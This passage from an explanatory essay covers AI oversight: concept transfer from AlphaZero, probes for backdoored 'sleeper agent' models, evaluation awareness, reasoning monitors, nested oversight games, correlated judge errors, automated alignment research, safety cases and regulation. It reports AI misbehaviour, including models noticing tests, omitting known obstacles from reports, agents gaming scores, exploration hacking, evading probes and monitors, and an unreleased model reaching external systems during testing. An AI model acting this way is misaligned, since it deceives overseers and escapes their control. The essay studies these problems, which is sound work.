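1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored the preferred line higher than the rejected ones at every step.
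3. They used positions that scored highly to train an early version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play such moves, and kept only the directions that made it better at new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of them.
4. They discarded a further 27.1% that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

They tested the method on ideas that people had already named. Directions for the presence of particular pieces were right in 99% of unseen cases at one stage of the network, and directions for the more complicated ideas used by the chess engine Stockfish were right in 76%. They also strengthened the direction for a known strategic theme while AlphaZero chose a move, and it then solved more puzzles on that theme. The directions that had done best on unseen positions helped most.

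Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles based on the new ideas. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles before trying a second set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, attacking a knight so that Black would push a pawn to drive the bishop away, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn push weakened Black's king, and in one line this let White give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why the detour was worth making.

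The numbers are small. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so together they went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No other group tried the second set without first studying AlphaZero's analysis, so it's unclear whether those puzzles were easier. One idea, which involved valuing space over material, didn't transfer at all. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move on a puzzle before the lesson missed it on a new one afterwards.

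It's also unclear how much the search inside the network contributed. Schut and colleagues found that the early version of AlphaZero learned an idea faster from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They didn't make this comparison with people, who might have learned as much from any good selection of AlphaZero's games. Still, the players' comments suggest that they understood several plans they had first missed, and some called the moves new or unnatural. This is good evidence that people can learn something of what a superior system knows, not just that it wins.

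The conditions were favourable, though. The grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and the club player who couldn't judge the engine's pawn push would probably have understood much less. AlphaZero's wins had proved its strength, so matching its moves was a reasonable measure of success. It also had no reason to hide anything from the players. A government learning energy policy from a model would have no comparable record to show that the lessons were sound.

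### When the interpretation is wrong

A probe can pass its checks and still fail on behaviour that nobody meant to train into a model, which is the case that matters. Researchers built a probe that scored 0.993, on the same scale as Li and colleagues' scores, at recognising bad code written by a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, which had learned to write convincing but incorrect programs without anyone intending it. Even after they tuned the method, the probe did little better than guessing.

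One possible reason is that Wen's model was wrong about its programs, in which case it may have had nothing inside it that marked an incorrect program as incorrect. The sleeper agent, by contrast, had learned two ways of behaving, so its activations had to differ between them. A reporter that perfectly translated a mistaken model's knowledge would pass on the same mistakes. Eliciting what a system knows therefore helps with concealment and misunderstanding, but it doesn't correct the system's own errors.

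The result is also a reason for caution about testing detection methods on planted faults. Faults planted in a model, like the flaws Leike suggested planting in answers, may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. A method that finds every planted fault may therefore still miss most of the others.

Some interpretations come with a better check. If someone claims that part of a network responds to mentions of chess, other people can use that description to predict when it will be active on new text, and then test those predictions. Good predictions show that the description is accurate for text of that kind, but not that it is complete. The same part might also respond to something that the sample didn't include and nobody has thought to look for.

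### Written reasoning

If a language model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, an evaluator can read this without needing a probe. But if the model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't reason at length mention being tested less than 1% of the time, and it isn't obvious from their behaviour that they are unaware of it.

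Anthropic compared the two sources of evidence in Claude Mythos Preview. A summary of its findings, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that the model's activations suggested it was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For individual turns in the conversations, the results were:

| Evidence that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
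|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear from the activations | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

At least one method clearly detected awareness in 7.6% of turns, and reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of those. In the 1.1% of turns where the model put its suspicion into words, the activations clearly showed awareness only about a quarter of the time. If the two methods were independent, both would have detected awareness in fewer than 0.1% of turns, so the overlap isn't a coincidence. But it is small enough that at least one of them must be missing a good deal. Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behavior in unusual cases.

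In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that monitors reading the model's reasoning were worse at catching misbehavior in some tests than they had been with GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts, though, that for now monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

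Actions are harder to misrepresent than reasons, because a deleted file is gone whatever the model wrote about it. Monitors can also check what a model writes against its activations, as Anthropic did. But if developers respond to a worrying remark by training the model until it stops making such remarks, they may change what it writes without changing what it does. Similarly, a model trained to get a low score from a probe might learn to represent the same information in a way the probe doesn't detect. Developers therefore have a reason to keep at least some of each kind of evidence out of training, so that it stays informative.

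## What chains of overseers and human oversight rules can deliver

Developers often use one model to monitor another, and then somebody has to check the monitor. Nested oversight addresses this with a chain of overseers. People oversee a model that is only slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, they use it to oversee a somewhat stronger model, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. No overseer faces a large capability gap, even if the last model is far more capable than the people who started the chain.

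Each overseer in a chain has to judge the next one correctly and report honestly, whereas the players in the chess ladder that measured the engine's lead over the club player only had to play. One bad judgement can put an untrustworthy model in charge of all the later ones.

### Four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treated each step as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a usually stronger Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Language models played both roles in four games:

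- Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden opponent
- Debate, in which the Guard judges between two debaters
- Backdoor Code, in which the Guard inspects a program for a hidden flaw
- Wargames, a simulated contest between an AI system and its monitor at a fictional company

The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, but only because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked; their flaws were no harder to spot.

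Engels and colleagues used these trends to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first Guard, with whatever number of steps worked best.

| Game | Chance of success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly evidence that oversight by debate works at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Its large lead over the other three games is misleading, since a Guard who played at random would almost never win those.

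All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 for a Llama model with three billion parameters to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. Since models have presumably improved both as Guards and as Houdinis, nobody can tell from these games whether oversight has become easier or harder.

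### When extra steps help

Suppose a chain has four steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others. All four succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 97.4% of the time. Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want a nuclear reactor's core to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. For a four-step chain to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 40,000.

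Adding steps can still help, because each step then covers a smaller gap. Suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table shows the results of the paper's formula for two cases. In the first, Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis and so win 91% of the time. In the second, equally capable Guards and Houdinis are evenly matched.

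| Number of steps | Success if Guards have the advantage | Success if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Splitting the gap into four steps more than triples the chance of success when Guards have the advantage. When they don't, every extra step lowers the chance, because it adds a contest the Guard will probably lose. A chain is therefore most promising for work that is easier to check than to fake, such as formal proofs, and least promising for work like energy policy, where a bad plan can look as good as a sound one.

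Developers would have to build a new chain for each generation of models. If they built two a year and each had a 95% chance of success, at least one would probably fail within seven years.

### Errors that models share

The 66% assumes that the steps fail independently. If the same cases defeated all four steps, the chain would succeed 90% of the time, because any case that the first step handled would get through the rest. For a given success rate per step, shared errors between steps therefore raise the chain's chance of success. But shared errors also make the 90% itself too high, because a model won't notice mistakes that come from a blind spot it shares with the model it oversees. A second overseer with the same blind spot won't catch them either.

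Suppose an oversight chain has four steps, and each step relies on three monitors that each miss 20% of serious problems. If the monitors' misses are independent, all three miss the same problem only 0.8% of the time, so the chain succeeds about 97% of the time. If the three always miss the same problems, each step succeeds 80% of the time. The chain then succeeds about 41% of the time if the steps fail independently, and at most 80% if the same problems get past every step.

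Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33% agreement. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

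Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers to mark the others. This method overrated models weaker than the judge and underrated stronger ones, since a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the correct answer wrong. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the other model 95%, the two can agree on at most 85% of the questions, so the better model can't score more than 85%. A weaker overseer used this way would underestimate how much more capable the next model in the chain is.

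Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The subtraction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, although they compared only models from different developers.

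Goel and colleagues also found that model judges favoured models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges still preferred similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Training on a weak supervisor's labels also tended to help a strong student more when the two made different mistakes. If these trends continue, developers will find it harder to build chains whose overseers differ from the models they oversee.

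Those were 2025 studies of models that are now old, but newer ones have similar results. Researchers often summarise the value of a panel as the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective judges = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

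The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, barely better than its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible answers.

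*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested how well three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could pick the better of two responses. The three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of questions, independent errors would coincide on about 0.6% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide on about 5%, so most of one judge's mistakes would also be the other's.

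Errors in the answer key may cause some of this overlap. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge is independently wrong about 4% of the questions. The judges will usually all be marked wrong on the mislabelled questions, so their recorded errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels had little effect, but they tested this on much less accurate open models, for which bad labels account for a smaller share of the recorded errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one of several possible causes that its data can't separate.

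Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about harmful responses, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68%. Developers would need some questions with trusted answers to know which panel to use.

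### When models do the safety research

A chain also depends on research into how to train and test each new model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a plan in which models do more and more of this research. Agents of one generation study the next, and the results go into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new model and use it to assess its successor.

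In August 2026, Anthropic tested one part of such a plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten known faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents could see a model's scores on several tests of the fault, but not the test questions.

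The best methods closed much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved scores on a test that the agents didn't know about, and on larger models. This is better evidence than the April study of automated researchers had, because the agents in that study could use the final test to develop their methods.

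Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on. However, only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, usually over 150 or more attempts per fault. The study is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas, but fairly good evidence that they could search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers.

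People chose the faults and the tests, but models did much of the judging. Language models marked some of the tests and ran the longer conversations used to audit the trained models' behaviour. A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, read the code for each method before allowing the agents to use it. A separate check after the experiments found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Opus 4.8 also made the final decision about what counted as cheating, so the true figure is probably higher if it shares the agents' blind spots.

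In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a less capable model train a slightly more capable one, as nested oversight requires. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

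This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but it may overstate how well the method works. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that supplied the final result. In the experiments with small models, the audit had been a separate test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. They acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Such a fault could leave overseers unable to predict how the model will behave when nobody can check it.

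*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives another reason for caution. Even if every study is sound, an overseer can underestimate the risk by treating studies as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that a model is covertly pursuing its own goal, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models work, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

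Human researchers share assumptions too. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose the bad ones, but an overconfident safety assessment may not be exposed until a misaligned model does serious harm. One suggested remedy is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine. This would leave less evidence to combine, but people would still have to judge whether the agents had condensed the research fairly.

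### What rules ask of human overseers

Legislators have mostly assumed that a competent person can oversee an AI system if its maker designs it properly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems for such oversight, including those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. She must also be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

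Article 14 can guarantee an overseer the power to override a system, but to use that power well she has to know whether a particular output is correct. That is a reasonable expectation when she knows the subject at least as well as the system does. If she knows it less well, she may have no good way to tell when to intervene. If the system is usually right, overruling it on a guess would probably add more mistakes than it removed.

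In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators would have to establish how capable a system is and how it will behave when nobody can check it. Working inside the company should help them a good deal, because they could see training records and models that outsiders never see. But access mainly supplies missing information, and it won't enable an evaluator to follow a model's proof that is too difficult for her.

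On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests would catch a model that recognises them. This kind of audit is useful because companies sometimes break promises. The auditor would need to answer the four questions about the system itself only if she also had to judge whether the controls were adequate.

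OpenAI has asked for stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Applying such rules requires measuring how capable a system is in the areas they cover. This is the part of evaluation that works best, up to the limit of the available tests. A developer or regulator could still be misled by a low score from a model that had deliberately underperformed.

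Rules also have to cover the right models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and EU law, covers models the company has released. It also covers models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Covering internal models matters for nested oversight because a model could supervise its successor long before anyone outside the company can use either.

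### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. Engineers already write safety cases for other dangerous technologies. A safety case for a system more capable than its evaluators must address how the system will behave when nobody can check its work, so it requires more of the overseer than any of the rules above.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one might look like for a system that does AI research inside a company and is slightly more capable than people. One copy of the system gives advice but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a report, and is then reset. The developer trains the system through debate and continues the training while people use it. To show that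 it is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of wrong answers small during use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of wrong answers.

The last claim makes the overseer's job much easier. Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers between rounds of training and 0.1% of them are wrong. The overseer has to find those ten wrong answers if a single one could cause lasting damage, but not if they can only waste some researchers' time. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm before the developer retrains the system.

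The other claims are harder to support. The claim about best play would be false if a model avoided certain strong arguments during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. The claim about wrong answers requires human judgements that are right often enough, and in some of the debate experiments models exploited their judges' mistakes. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind today, though they are hopeful about improving the methods.

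*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole line of work from the perspective of safety engineering. Engineers in established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly presented it as a justification for a system that already exists. This criticism seems fair for some of the work, but less so for the debate sketch, which starts with how the developer should train the system. Starting the safety case earlier would help developers avoid known hazards, but they would still have to judge evidence that they can't fully follow.

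### Whether oversight can keep pace

Researchers disagree about what to do if these methods improve more slowly than AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer have described plans in which AI systems gradually take over alignment research. The argument for extending supervision step by step is that if the gap between generations stays small, as it may, each generation could do the research needed to align the next, and people would never have to evaluate a vastly superior system directly. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is modest evidence for this, at least for faults that researchers can already measure.

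The best objection is that people might not notice when a step fails. They would then use a flawed assessment to choose the next overseer, and that overseer's work would make the following assessment look sound. Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both the safety case sketch and the paper that raises this objection. They evidently think that step-by-step oversight is worth developing and that developers could easily trust it too much.

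Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international agreement to halt the development of AI systems much smarter than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can't learn to control such a system by trial and error, because humanity may not survive the first serious failure. Amodei's milder proposal to pace the frontier would slow development to give safety work more time.

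A halt to building more capable AI systems would avoid relying on a chain of overseers that nobody can verify. It would also be hard to enforce, because a single country or company that kept building could defeat its purpose. Even if everyone complied, someone would eventually have to decide whether it was safe to resume, and would need better evaluation methods than exist now. Researchers could develop some of these methods on existing models during the halt, but couldn't test them on more capable systems without building those systems. The decision to resume would therefore still involve some extrapolation.

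In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems will become far more capable than people who use AI. They also think people can keep control without understanding everything a system does, through audits, monitoring, restricted access and mechanisms that halt it when something goes wrong. On this view, overseers should concentrate on what a system does in the world.

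People have already used that power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. It was strengthening them because an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI restarted the run later that month. The company could act because people recognised that what the model had done was wrong without needing to understand how it reasoned.

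But by then the model had already reached the external systems. Judging a system by its outcomes works when harm is visible, arrives early and can be reversed. Officials following a bad thirty-year energy plan might see nothing alarming for a decade, and by then they could have built the wrong power stations. The power to halt a system also helps only if people are willing to use it, and a system that persuades better than professional canvassers could give them convincing reasons to wait.
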